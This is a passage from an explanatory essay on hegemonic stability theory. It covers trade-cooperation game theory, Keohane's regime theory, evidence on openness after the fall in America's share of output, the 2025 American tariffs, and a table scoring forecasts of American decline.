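But shutting states out of trade concessions takes a lot of bargaining. If every pair of countries negotiated its own trade treaty, ten countries would need 45 treaties and twenty would need 190. Stone and colleagues credit the political scientist Kenneth Oye with observing that governments deliberately made trade concessions public. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a tariff cut for one member applies to all of them, which saves bargaining but lets small countries benefit without offering much in return. Some benefits are public whatever governments do. The International Monetary Fund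 (IMF) can refuse to lend to a non-member, but it cannot stop that country from benefiting when a loan to another prevents a panic. Kindleberger's argument is therefore stronger for financial crises than for tariffs.

The political scientist John Conybeare argued in 1984, according to Stone and colleagues' summary, that a hegemon may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker countries. In trade, it could do so with the optimal tariff.

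Suppose a large country imports 100 units of a good at a price of 10 and then adds a tariff of 1. Because it buys so much, foreign sellers cut their price to 9.5. Its own buyers now pay 10.5 and import 90 units. The country saves 0.5 on each of those units, or 45 in all, and loses about 2.5 on the purchases that no longer take place, so it gains 42.5. The foreign sellers lose 47.5. If two large countries do this to each other, each gains 42.5 from its own tariff and loses 47.5 from the other's, so both are 5 worse off.

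A dominant state may have a motive to close its own market as well as the power to keep others open. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied to Conybeare that concern for its long-run reputation could restrain such a state. The model in *Unilateral Trade Liberalization* supports this view. When domestic opponents block a tariff cut in one of two countries, the other may still do better to cut its own tariff and wait, provided the relationship continues. But the same concern for the future can restrain middling states too, so Gowa's reply explains why a hegemon might keep its market open without showing that the system needs a hegemon.

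### When repeated dealings are enough

States cannot hand final control of their conduct to a higher authority, so they cannot guarantee their promises, as Oye notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. Suppose two states each choose whether to keep their market open (cooperate) or close it (defect). There are four possible payoffs:

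- T, the temptation, goes to a state that closes its market while the other stays open.
- R, the reward, goes to each if both stay open.
- P, the punishment, goes to each if both close.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that stays open while the other closes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's payoff is highest when it defects and the other cooperates (T), lower when both cooperate (R), lower still when both defect (P), and lowest when it cooperates and the other defects (S). R must also be greater than the average of T and S, so that the two states cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

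Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the states meet only once, each does better by closing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is open, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is closed. Both therefore close and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had stayed open.

Now suppose that they meet again and again, with no fixed last round. Let d be the value today of one point received in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will continue. Suppose also that each state cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. The two options are worth:

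Cooperate: R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

Defect now: T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Cooperation is worth at least as much when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At d = 0.5, cooperation and defection are both worth 6, but at d = 0.8 cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. The payoffs in Keohane's illustration, 4, 3, 2 and 1, also give a threshold of 0.5. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the tariff example, where T is 42.5, R is 0 and P is −5, so d must be at least 0.89.

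The threshold depends on how long cheating can go unpunished. Suppose a government values a point next year at 0.95 of a point now. With the original payoffs, cooperation holds if the other side detects cheating and responds within 13 years, since 0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51. In the tariff example, the limit is two years.

This condition does not include a hegemon, but it shows only that cooperation is possible. Two states that expect each other to defect can keep defecting forever, because neither gains by stopping first. A more forgiving strategy also requires more patience. Under tit for tat, where each state copies the other's last move, d must be at least 0.67 with these payoffs, or a state could gain by alternating between defecting and cooperating. With many states, it is also harder to tell who cheated and to agree on who should respond. Keohane thought the number of states was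 manageable among the rich market economies, whose economic summits brought together only seven leaders.

### What regimes add

Keohane wanted to show that even purely self-interested governments would have reason to build international regimes and obey them. His theory, which he had sketched in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), begins with repeated dealings between governments and adds several ways in which rules make those dealings work better.

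A regime makes many separate decisions part of one continuing relationship. Suppose manufacturers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas. Considered alone, the quotas might be worth it. But if they break GATT rules, other governments may respond when the country tries to sell its semiconductors abroad.

Governments also need to know whether their partners are likely to keep their word. Keohane compares them to buyers of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offers less for both, so the owner of a sound car may refuse to sell, even when a sale would have benefited both sides. Similarly, a government will discount the promises of a partner whose intentions it cannot judge. Regimes help by setting standards for judging conduct, employing staff who give members the same information, and bringing officials into regular contact. Keohane concludes that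 open governments have an advantage, since outsiders can see how firmly they support a deal. Stone and colleagues model this as an investment that speeds up the game. Members spot violations sooner and settle disputes faster, which raises d in the arithmetic above.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that under ideal conditions the parties to a dispute could reach an efficient bargain without a government to impose one. In Keohane's version, a paint factory's soot does more than $20,000 of damage to a laundry's washing. The laundry could prevent this with $20,000 of indoor dryers, but the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both gain. Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, so Keohane argues that states need institutions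 to supply what is missing. A regime settles the general rules once, which makes each new issue easier to negotiate. It also groups related issues, so the same officials can trade a concession on one for help on another.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies similar reasoning to the great powers. Together they may have a hegemon's resources and worldwide interests, but they still need an institution that lets them collaborate.

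Reputation matters because retaliation is often weak. A violation may harm each of a hundred countries too little for any of them to respond, even if the total damage is large. By 1984, governments had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. The fear of setting a bad precedent isn't much of a deterrent either, since most of the harm falls on others. A bad reputation, however, hurts the offender itself, because other governments will demand better terms or refuse its next proposal. Reputation works as a deterrent only if other governments can see the offence and expect to deal with the offender again.

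Keohane finally separates creating a regime from keeping one. Founders have to overcome the uncertainty and bargaining costs that the regime is supposed to reduce, so they may need a hegemon or a severe crisis to get started. An existing regime already supplies the information and contacts. Suppose a regime would cost 50 to build and then give its members benefits worth 40 after upkeep. They would not build it, but if a hegemon had already done so, they would keep it. A dominant state could therefore be important when a regime is founded but unnecessary later.

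This asymmetry makes the theory harder to test. Keohane expected a long lag between the loss of dominance and any breakdown of the rules, but he did not say how long. Krasner's amended theory has the same weakness. Keohane's version is somewhat easier to test, because it implies that regimes with good monitoring and close contact between officials should last longer than those without. Keohane's cases were trade, money and oil.

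### When other states' gains are a threat

The political scientist Joseph Grieco thought Keohane had misunderstood the realists he was trying to answer. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argues that states worry about more than cheating. He starts from the same premise as the security version of hegemonic stability theory, that a state fears its partner, however honest, will gain more from a deal. In a passage Lieshout quotes, he says such a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if that means giving up large gains of its own.

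A simple formula shows how this affects the repeated game. A state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state cares about the gap. If a deal gives it 3 and its partner 5, its satisfaction is 3 − 2k. This is negative when k is above 1.5, so the state refuses the deal.

Even an equal deal becomes harder to sustain, because cheating now has the added benefit of putting the cheater ahead of the other state. With the earlier payoffs, T rises from 5 to 5 + 5k, while R and P stay the same.

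| k | Smallest d that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.93 |

For the patient government that could tolerate a 13-year delay in punishing a cheat, the limit falls to four years when k is 1.

Grieco's objection is strongest when two rivals are much more powerful than all other states, one could turn its gains into military power, and war between them is a real possibility. It is weaker among several states of similar size. If A gains 3 from a deal with B, and B gains 5, A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of C and D, which get nothing. If A refuses, B may make the deal with C instead. The objection is also weaker among allies who do not expect to fight each other, or when the side that gains more can compensate the other. Keohane admits that governments may resist a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more, but he designed his theory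 mainly for the advanced market economies, most of which were American allies.

### Who pays how much?

Arguments that a small group of states can cooperate without a dominant one often leave out bargaining. If three states would each gain 40 from a deal that costs 100, they could divide the cost in many ways that leave all of them better off. One state could insist on paying only 21, so that the others pay 39.5 each. Any of the three could threaten to walk away unless it gets those terms, because the deal needs all of them. The surplus is only 20, and a long negotiation could easily use it up.

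The states may also understate how much they value order. If each of the three claims to gain only 30, the total is 90, and a project that would have benefited everyone looks too expensive. A single state that gains 110 can avoid the negotiation by paying for the project itself.

Governments often solve part of this problem with a formula. Contributions to the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank roughly follow economic size, as Stone and colleagues note, and trade agreements often call for proportional tariff cuts. A formula reduces haggling, but it can drive out states for which the standard share is too high. Punishing shirkers is also a problem, because when nobody can exclude a shirker from a public good, the others can punish it only by giving up the good themselves. In the model, they will do this only if the shirker's contribution was large enough to be worth winning back.

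States therefore find it hardest to share costs when many of them are involved, their gains are hard to measure, no formula exists and time is short. A financial panic can meet all these conditions, which is another reason to take Kindleberger more seriously on crises than on tariffs. A few states renewing the budget of an established organisation face a much easier problem.

### Do regimes merely reflect power?

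According to Stone and colleagues, Gilpin argues that dominant powers build international institutions to serve their own interests. If so, the rules may have no influence of their own, and states cooperate because these powers still want them to.

Keohane accepts much of this. He says that the strongest members' preferences count most, and that weak states may join a regime because staying out would be worse. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the size of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American economic plans. He also warns that regimes can harm outsiders and need not improve the world as a whole. He claims only that rules, once in place, change which actions serve a government's interests.

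The two views are hard to tell apart while the founding power remains dominant, because the rules serve its interests. They differ once power shifts or a rule starts to hurt a strong state. Gilpin's view fits better if that state ignores the rule at once, or rewrites it without giving anything in return. If the state follows the rule for years to its own disadvantage, the rule itself probably influences its behaviour. Keohane's American example includes both kinds of behaviour, since the United States spent some years following Bretton Woods rules that limited its freedom of action, then broke them unilaterally in August 1971.

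## What happened to cooperation as the American share of the world economy fell?

Most economic cooperation among the rich market economies outlasted the fall in the American share of their output, which happened mainly between the early 1950s and the mid-1970s. Trade kept growing faster than production, and international lending grew much faster than either. But fixed exchange rates and Western control of the oil price did not survive. Scholars still disagree about whether this record counts against hegemonic stability theory, because some deny that the United States had stopped being dominant.

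### The forecasts of the 1970s

Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all believed that American dominance was already fading or gone when they wrote. According to Webb and Krasner, Kindleberger thought it had ended between 1963 and 1971. Gilpin thought the decline began after the mid-1960s, and Krasner thought it began as early as 1960. All three expected the world economy to become less open and less stable. They thought the United States, Japan and the European Economic Community (EEC, the forerunner of the European Union) could not prevent this by acting together, so they ruled out the kind of shared leadership that Snidal later described.

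The stronger the original claim, the more continued openness would damage the theory. Editors who reprinted Krasner's 1976 article say he held that free trade requires a leading power. Webb and Krasner deny that the theory's founders went that far. Krasner had allowed for openness among many small states, and Kindleberger was mainly concerned with keeping an open system going during a crisis. If dominance only makes openness more likely, one open period without a dominant state counts against the theory but does not refute it.

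### How far did the American share fall?

Webb and Krasner checked the forecasts about fifteen years later. They used the three theorists' measures of power, including the American share of output in the OECD, a group of rich market economies.

| American share of | Around 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD output | 57.7 (1953) | 53.4 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
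| World trade | 33.2 (1948) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| World monetary reserves | 50.1 (1950) | 32.3 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 14.0 |

They concluded that American power declined until about 1970 and then held steady. In their view, the theorists of the mid-1970s described the past correctly but wrongly assumed that the decline would continue.

The sharp fall in the American share of output between 1960 and 1970 may partly reflect a change of measure. The 1960 figure uses market exchange rates, while the later ones use purchasing power parities, which correct for price differences between countries. Krasner (1990), in *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy*, gives a series at exchange rates that starts from the same 57.7 and 53.4 per cent. The share in that series is still 47.2 per cent in 1970, then drops to 38.1 per cent in 1975 and stays between 34 and 39 per cent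 until 1988. Nearly half of the fall from 1953 to 1975 therefore came in the last five years, when the dollar was losing value. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner were writing during the steepest part of the fall.

Other measures are harder to interpret. The United States went from a major creditor to the world's largest debtor. Its share of the foreign direct investment flowing into rich countries rose from 4 per cent in 1960 to 51 per cent in 1986. Krasner points out that a country that depends on foreign capital has less freedom to set its own interest rates. But the United States could borrow in its own currency, which no other country could do on a large scale, and foreign exporters had come to depend on American customers.

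### Trade and lending

Webb and Krasner compared growth in trade with growth in production to see whether trade was becoming less open. The table gives the average annual percentage growth in the volume of world goods exports and in world goods production. A ratio above 1 means trade grew faster than production.

| Period | Trade | Output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1953 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.20 |
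| 1954–1959 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.26 |
| 1960–1969 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 1.45 |
| 1970–1979 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.40 |
| 1980–1987 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.38 |

Trade grew only a third as fast in the 1980s as in the 1960s, but output growth slowed by almost as much. The ratio of trade growth to output growth therefore hardly changed, and it stayed higher than in the 1950s, when American dominance was undisputed. The ratio is an imperfect measure of policy, because cheaper shipping and the spread of multinational firms can raise it even if governments do nothing. Still, a return to the closed markets of the 1930s should have brought it well below 1.

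National figures show the same trend. Exports and imports together rose from 11 to 22 per cent of American output between 1970 and 1987, and from 40 to 58 per cent of West German output. In all of the seven largest rich economies except Japan and France, trade was a larger share of output in 1987 than in any pre-war period for which Webb and Krasner had data. Part of the increase during the 1970s came from higher oil prices, which raised the value of trade without raising its volume. Japan's ratio rose from 20 per cent in 1970 to 31 per cent in 1980, then fell to 22 per cent by 1987.

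The rich countries also did not retreat into blocs with their poorer neighbours, as several had done between the wars. Latin America's share of North American trade fell from 15.6 per cent in 1963 to 9.6 per cent in 1986, and Africa's share of EEC trade fell from 7.0 to 3.9 per cent. Trade within the EEC, however, grew from 23.5 to 29.3 per cent of its members' total.

Finance opened the most. International bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985, in current prices. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but world output in current prices grew only about eightfold, while bank credit grew more than a hundredfold. Governments also dismantled many of their capital controls during the 1970s and 1980s, after the supposed loss of American dominance. Webb and Krasner note that even some supporters of the theory, including Gilpin, recognised this as a problem.

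The theory is about stability as well as openness, however, and finance in this period was open but unstable. Banks lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s, partly because they had oil exporters' earnings to invest and because inflation made real interest rates negative. When the loans went bad in the early 1980s, living standards in several debtor countries fell sharply.

### What weakened

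By the 1980s tariffs among the industrial countries were too low to matter much. The Tokyo Round of GATT negotiations had finished lowering them in the late 1970s. But governments were turning to other barriers, such as quotas and agreements in which an exporting country limited its own sales. Products under such restrictions made up 6 per cent of American manufactured imports in 1980 and 13 per cent in 1983. In the EEC their share rose from 11 to 15 per cent.

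Webb and Krasner could not say whether these barriers were worse than the tariffs and quotas of the 1950s, because nobody had comparable estimates for the earlier period. The measure also misses quotas strict enough to keep a product out altogether, because it counts restricted goods by how much of them a country imports. The barriers were concentrated in a few long-protected industries, chiefly farming, textiles, fuel and steel. The Tokyo Round also moved away from GATT's usual rule of equal treatment, since only the countries that signed its codes on non-tariff barriers could claim the benefits.

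In Keohane's terms, harmony exists when governments' policies suit each other without adjustment, and cooperation occurs when their policies clash and they negotiate changes. Disputes over steel or textiles therefore do not show that cooperation has ended. In *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?* (1985), the political scientist Bruce Russett quotes Keohane's finding that the trade regime had suffered "substantial erosion" but that trade wars had not followed. Governments had worked hard to settle their disputes, though their efforts were "not always addressed to liberal ends". Two governments that agree to limit sales of steel, for example, are cooperating to restrict trade. So Keohane's evidence supports his claim that cooperation can outlast hegemony better than it supports the claim that open trade can.

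The international monetary system lost its central rule when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. Exchange rates then moved more widely than almost anyone had expected. The economists Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky, whom Russett cites, argued that floating rates had helped to preserve the liberal economic order. When a currency comes under pressure, a government defending a fixed rate may restrict imports, whereas a floating currency can fall instead. Keohane titled his chapter on this period "The Incomplete Decline of Hegemonic Regimes", a description that fits both trade and money.

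### Oil and the International Energy Agency

Oil fits the theory best. After the 1967 Middle East war, Arab exporters cut production to punish Israel's supporters, and the United States and other producers in the Western Hemisphere pumped more to make up the difference. By the 1973 war, the United States was a net importer with no spare capacity. The exporters cut production again, and this time the price quadrupled. Colgan's *Partial Hegemony* (2020) reports that nearly all scholars of the time, including Keohane, accepted the theory's explanation of this reversal.

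The importing countries responded in 1974 by founding the International Energy Agency. Under its emergency scheme, members had to hold stocks of oil, cut consumption in a crisis and share the available oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent or more. By about 1980 the agency had 21 members, which used roughly three-quarters of the oil consumed outside the communist countries.

The scheme failed its first serious test. According to *Political Economy of World Energy*, the Iranian revolution cost Europe about 50 million tonnes of oil and Japan about 25 million. The members did not activate the scheme. Although overall supplies were adequate, European and Japanese buyers rushed to the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes, and outbid each other until prices rose sharply. Each buyer had good reason to build up stocks while it could, but their combined buying caused the price rise they feared.

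Governments managed better after September 1980, when war between Iran and Iraq cut oil supplies again. Through the International Energy Agency, they urged oil companies to stay out of the spot market and draw on their stocks, and the panic of the previous year did not recur. This looks like the learning that Keohane expected from a regime. But companies began this crisis with unusually large stocks, and demand was already falling, so the Agency had a much easier task than in 1979.

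The Agency was also not a clear case of cooperation without a leader. Keohane (1978), in *The international energy agency*, found that governments bargained over its major decisions and that the United States had the most influence. The inner circle consisted of the United States, Germany and the Agency's own staff. Gottlieb is more negative, concluding in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation* that Western countries failed to rebuild a workable oil regime after American power in this area declined. He judges them by whether they could counter the power of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, but an arrangement for sharing shortages could be useful to importers without doing that.

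### Lags, crises and the Cold War

Webb and Krasner concluded that if stability is possible only under a hegemon, and the United States was no longer one, then the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" for the theory to be right. This was a considerable admission from Krasner, one of the theory's founders. He and Webb then considered several ways a supporter might rescue the theory.

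One possible explanation is that the effects of losing power lag behind the loss, as both Krasner and Keohane expected, though Webb and Krasner acknowledged that nobody had worked out how long the lag should be. If it were the 50 years or so that Krasner's account gave Britain, an American decline that began in 1960 would not have to produce closure until about 2010. With a lag that long, the people who made the forecast in the 1970s could not test it within their working lives.

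Another defence is that Kindleberger's argument had not faced a real test. He was writing about crises, and in the crises of the early 1980s the United States still acted as he thought a leader should, keeping its market open during a recession and arranging emergency finance for the largest debtors. It did so again in 2008, when foreign banks ran short of dollars and the Federal Reserve lent other central banks more than $500 billion. These episodes are consistent with Kindleberger's argument, but they cannot show what would have happened without American help.

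Webb and Krasner preferred a security explanation. The countries that opened their economies to each other were all American allies against the Soviet Union, so none had much reason to worry if a partner gained more. Krasner's 1990 paper shows how far the United States went to strengthen its allies. In 1953 American military purchases in Japan were worth 70 per cent of Japan's commercial exports. But the United States restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, which the National Academy of Sciences estimated cost American firms $9 billion a year in lost sales.

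The contrast between allies and enemies is good evidence that security mattered. If this explanation is right, the allies should have become more suspicious of each other's gains once the Soviet threat had gone. Yet after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the allies went on to found the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. This test is inconclusive, because the collapse also left the United States without a military rival, and a supporter of hegemonic stability theory could say that renewed American dominance had kept trade open.

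### Had American dominance ended?

Russett thought the question rested on a false premise. He distinguished a state's power base, resources such as output and weapons, from its control over outcomes. In a passage quoted in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, he conceded that nearly every measure of the American power base had fallen, though most showed "merely a shrunken lead for the front-runner". But he thought the outcomes the United States cared about had changed much less, especially when security was counted alongside economics. He attributed this partly to the spread of American culture and ideas, and partly to the kind of order the United States had built. Much of that order benefited the United States in particular, so the country had reason to keep supporting it even with a smaller lead.

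In *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* (1987), the British political economist Susan Strange divided power in the world economy among four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. A state with structural power shapes the conditions under which others have to act, and she judged that the United States still dominated all four structures. Strange blamed many of the world economy's problems on American domestic politics. She suspected that Americans found the idea of lost power convenient because it relieved them of responsibility for the effects of their policies. In a passage that the blog post *Can you guess the source?* (2011) reproduces, she added that American scholars who spread the idea might be making cooperation harder, since a country that believes the system has no leader will tend to look after itself.

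Helen Milner and Jack Snyder replied that Strange's evidence did not prove her case. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1988) answered that the necessary evidence could be collected in principle, but that doing so would be too difficult. That is a weak answer from someone who called the opposing view a myth. Her point about finance was sound, though, because a country that issues the world's main currency has power that its share of monetary reserves does not reflect.

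If Russett and Strange were right that the United States had not declined, the survival of open trade does not count against the theory, which is about what happens after a hegemon declines. Suppose that under the theory, openness had a 90 per cent chance of lasting if the United States was still dominant and a 20 per cent chance if it was not. Suppose also that under a rival view, in which dominance makes no difference, the chance was 70 per cent either way. The table shows how the open trade of the 1980s should change the beliefs of someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely.

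| Chance that the United States was still dominant | Chance of openness, if the theory is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.29 | 22 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 55 per cent | 0.79 | 44 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.29 | 56 per cent |

Fifteen years of open trade provide very little evidence for or against hegemonic stability theory if it is unclear whether American dominance had ended. Those years count more heavily against the forecasts of the 1970s, because Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had committed themselves to the view that dominance was ending.

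Using Russett's argument to defend the theory also risks circular reasoning. If control over outcomes is the test of dominance, and a stable, open economy is one of those outcomes, then the open economy's survival becomes part of the proof that the United States was still dominant, and by definition the order could never outlast the hegemon. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure dominance by resources alone, and by that measure the American lead had certainly shrunk.

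*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* offers a third reading: from the mid-1970s, the leading market economies together replaced the United States as the stabiliser, through what became the Group of Seven (G7). At the Bonn summit of 1978, for example, the United States agreed to raise its domestic oil prices as part of a joint plan to revive the world economy. Other members accepted unpopular measures of their own, such as deficit spending, even though every country had reason to back out. If this reading is right, the clearest mistake the theory's founders made was their pessimism about joint action.

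### Partial hegemony

The argument over whether the United States was a hegemon assumes that dominance is all or nothing. Colgan rejects this assumption using evidence from oil, the area where the theory seemed strongest. He divides oil politics into the question of how much oil to produce and the question of who owns the oil fields. The United States and the Western oil companies did lose control over production levels in the 1970s, but the American position grew stronger on ownership.

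After 1973 the United States expanded its military presence in the Persian Gulf. It protected several oil-producing monarchies in return for economic benefits, an arrangement that Britain had begun, and it acted to stop any one government from controlling most of the region's oil. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States led the war to reverse it. Colgan argues that a theorist in 1980 who saw OPEC's success as a symptom of general American decline would naturally have expected the United States to withdraw from the Gulf, as Britain had between 1968 and 1971, rather than expand its presence there.

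In a 1990 paper written while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia, Krasner saw the deployment as a result of lost power, because the United States could no longer steady the oil market by other means. Colgan sees the same deployment as evidence of continuing military dominance. Both descriptions can be true, which is a good reason to ask what a state can dominate instead of whether it is dominant.

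Colgan explains changes in order by what each participant gains from an arrangement and what punishment it can expect for breaking it. A leading state can punish with military force, with economic pressure, or by helping install or remove another country's leaders. If one of these tools becomes too costly, the arrangements that depend on it are in danger, but others may survive. Arrangements that benefit everyone can last without the threat of punishment, as Keohane argued. In *Oil and Order* (2021), a later version of the same chapter, Colgan suggests that the United States is now moving to partial hegemony in other areas, possibly including technological innovation, investment and cyber security.

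Colgan's theory fits the mixed record since 1970 better than a single verdict on world politics as a whole does. But it is also easier to fit to any record, because a researcher who divides world politics into enough parts will always find some that changed and some that did not. To test the theory on a new case, a researcher would have to define the parts, and say which tools each depends on, before looking at what happened.

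### The American turn to tariffs

In 2025 the United States raised its own trade barriers, which provided a different kind of test. That April President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from most countries. By November the Budget Lab at Yale estimated the average effective American tariff at about 17 per cent, up from about 2.5 per cent at the start of the year and the highest since the 1930s. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the emergency powers law behind many of these tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling did not affect Trump's tariffs on steel, cars and other goods, which had a separate legal basis. Trump then turned to a 1974 trade law that allows a duty of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, or longer if Congress agrees.

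The United States also left agreements it had helped to create. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in January 2026 he announced it would leave 66 more international bodies.

The WTO reported that the volume of world goods trade was 4.9 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Part of this growth came from American importers buying ahead of the tariffs, and nearly half came from chips, servers and other equipment for artificial intelligence, so the figure is a poor guide to the tariffs' lasting effect. The WTO also estimated that 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place on its standard terms, down from about 80 per cent.

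Other governments kept several arrangements going without the United States. After it left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement, in 2017, the other eleven countries suspended 22 of its provisions, many of them American demands, and brought the rest into force in 2018. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU, China and others set up a substitute for disputes among themselves, and Britain joined it in 2025. Members of the WHO adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing dangerous pathogens for later negotiation. They also cut the organisation's planned two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. These cases support Keohane's view that keeping an existing regime is easier than building a new one, though they also show that the remaining members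 may have to accept a reduced version.

American weakness probably did not cause the change. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about a quarter of world output in 2016, when it was promoting the Pacific agreement, and about the same share in 2025. A theory that explains openness by the distribution of power has trouble explaining why policy reversed when power had hardly changed. The United States could also still extract concessions. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. China did retaliate, and restricted its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, after which both governments reduced their demands. Colgan's idea of partial hegemony would predict this unevenness.

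Keohane had always distinguished power from willingness. In 1984 he wrote that the United States had fewer resources than in the 1950s and was less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, 31 years later, Keohane (2016) recalled having said that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership. The tariffs fit the claim about willingness much better than the claim about ability. In a rejoinder in the same journal issue, *The United States and China*, Krasner maintained that power is still the most important single factor in explaining international regimes. The events of 2025 are hard to square with that view unless he adds, as he did in 1976, that domestic politics determines when a state uses its power and for what.

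The tariffs are weak support for the closure that Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner predicted, because they came half a century late. The American share of output had stopped falling quickly in the mid-1970s, and many other causes had come and gone since then. The security version can explain high tariffs on China, a military rival, but not new tariffs on Canada, Japan and the EU. Conybeare's argument that a dominant state has the most to gain from exploiting its partners fits the new policy more closely, and it implies that a hegemon can endanger open trade.

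Kindleberger's central claim concerned financial panics, so evidence about tariffs does not test it. The closest test would be a worldwide shortage of dollars in which the Federal Reserve refused to lend abroad. Other central banks could pool their reserves, but they could not create more dollars.

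## Have forecasts of American decline failed, and why?

Most well-known forecasts of American decline that gave a date have failed. About once a decade since 1957, politicians, journalists and scholars have announced that another power was overtaking the United States. In 2026 the United States still has the largest economy at market prices and the strongest armed forces. But few of these forecasts came from a theory of cycles or hegemony, so their failure is weak evidence against those theories. A more modest prediction, that the American share of world output would shrink as other countries grew, has come true by one common measure but much less clearly by another.

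### Huntington's five waves

Declinism is the recurrent claim that the United States is losing or will soon lose its leading position. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988), Huntington popularized the term and counted five waves of declinism since the 1950s.

The first wave followed the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, in October 1957. A secret government study that year, the Gaither Report, warned that the Soviet economy was growing 50 percent faster than the American one. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, campaigned on a "missile gap". According to Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026), an essay that retraces Huntington's waves, some experts claimed the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range missiles. That was roughly a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which was itself too high.

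The Vietnam War brought the second wave, and the oil embargo of 1973 brought the third. The fourth came at the end of the 1970s, when Americans faced a revolution in Iran, another jump in oil prices and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A lobby group called the Committee on the Present Danger warned that the Soviet Union was arming to fight and win a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan, who sat on its board, took up the warning in his 1980 campaign.

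The fifth wave grew out of American budget and trade deficits and the success of Japanese industry. Its most famous book was *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), in which the historian Paul Kennedy argued that the United States was suffering from "imperial overstretch". In his view, decades of military spending had diverted money from productive investment, which slowed growth and weakened the economy that paid for the armed forces.

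Josef Joffe, publisher of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, also counts five waves, but not the same five. Lind (2014), in *The Myth of America's Triumph*, reports that Joffe treats the 1970s as a single wave and adds two later ones, over China and the financial crisis of 2008. As with the lists of global wars, the count depends on where each writer draws the boundaries.

### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the forecasts below appear in *Histories of Decline* or in an essay by Joffe that the United States Studies Centre published. "None" means that the forecaster gave no measure or no date.

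| Forecaster | Claim | Measure | Horizon | Basis | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither Report, 1957 | Soviet military spending may be double America's | military budgets | 1980 | official study | partly right |
| John F. Kennedy, late 1950s | the US loses its nuclear superiority | nuclear forces | 1960 | campaign | wrong |
| Richard Nixon, 1968 | the Soviet Union reaches missile parity | missile numbers | 1970 | campaign | about right |
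| Unnamed scholars, Vietnam years | Japan's output catches up with America's | national output | 1985 or 1990 | extrapolation | wrong |
| Charles Kindleberger, mid-1970s | the dollar is "finished as international money" | none | none | partly hegemonic theory | wrong so far |
| Committee on the Present Danger, late 1970s | the Soviet Union gains a war-winning nuclear lead | nuclear forces | early 1980s | lobbying | wrong |
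| Paul Kennedy, 1987 | relative decline through overstretch | share of output, military burden | none | theory from history | partly right |
| Clyde Prestowitz, 1988 | the American century is over and Japan is a new superpower | none | none | trade policy | wrong about Japan |
| George Friedman and Meredith LeBard, 1991 | the US and Japan go to war | a war | about 20 years | geopolitics | wrong |
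| Goldman Sachs, 2003 | China's economy overtakes America's | output at market prices | about 2040 | growth model | open |
| Peer Steinbrück, 2008 | the US loses its status as financial superpower | none | none | politics | wrong so far |
| US intelligence analysts, 2008 | the US has less power in a multipolar world | none | 2025 | official study | partly right |

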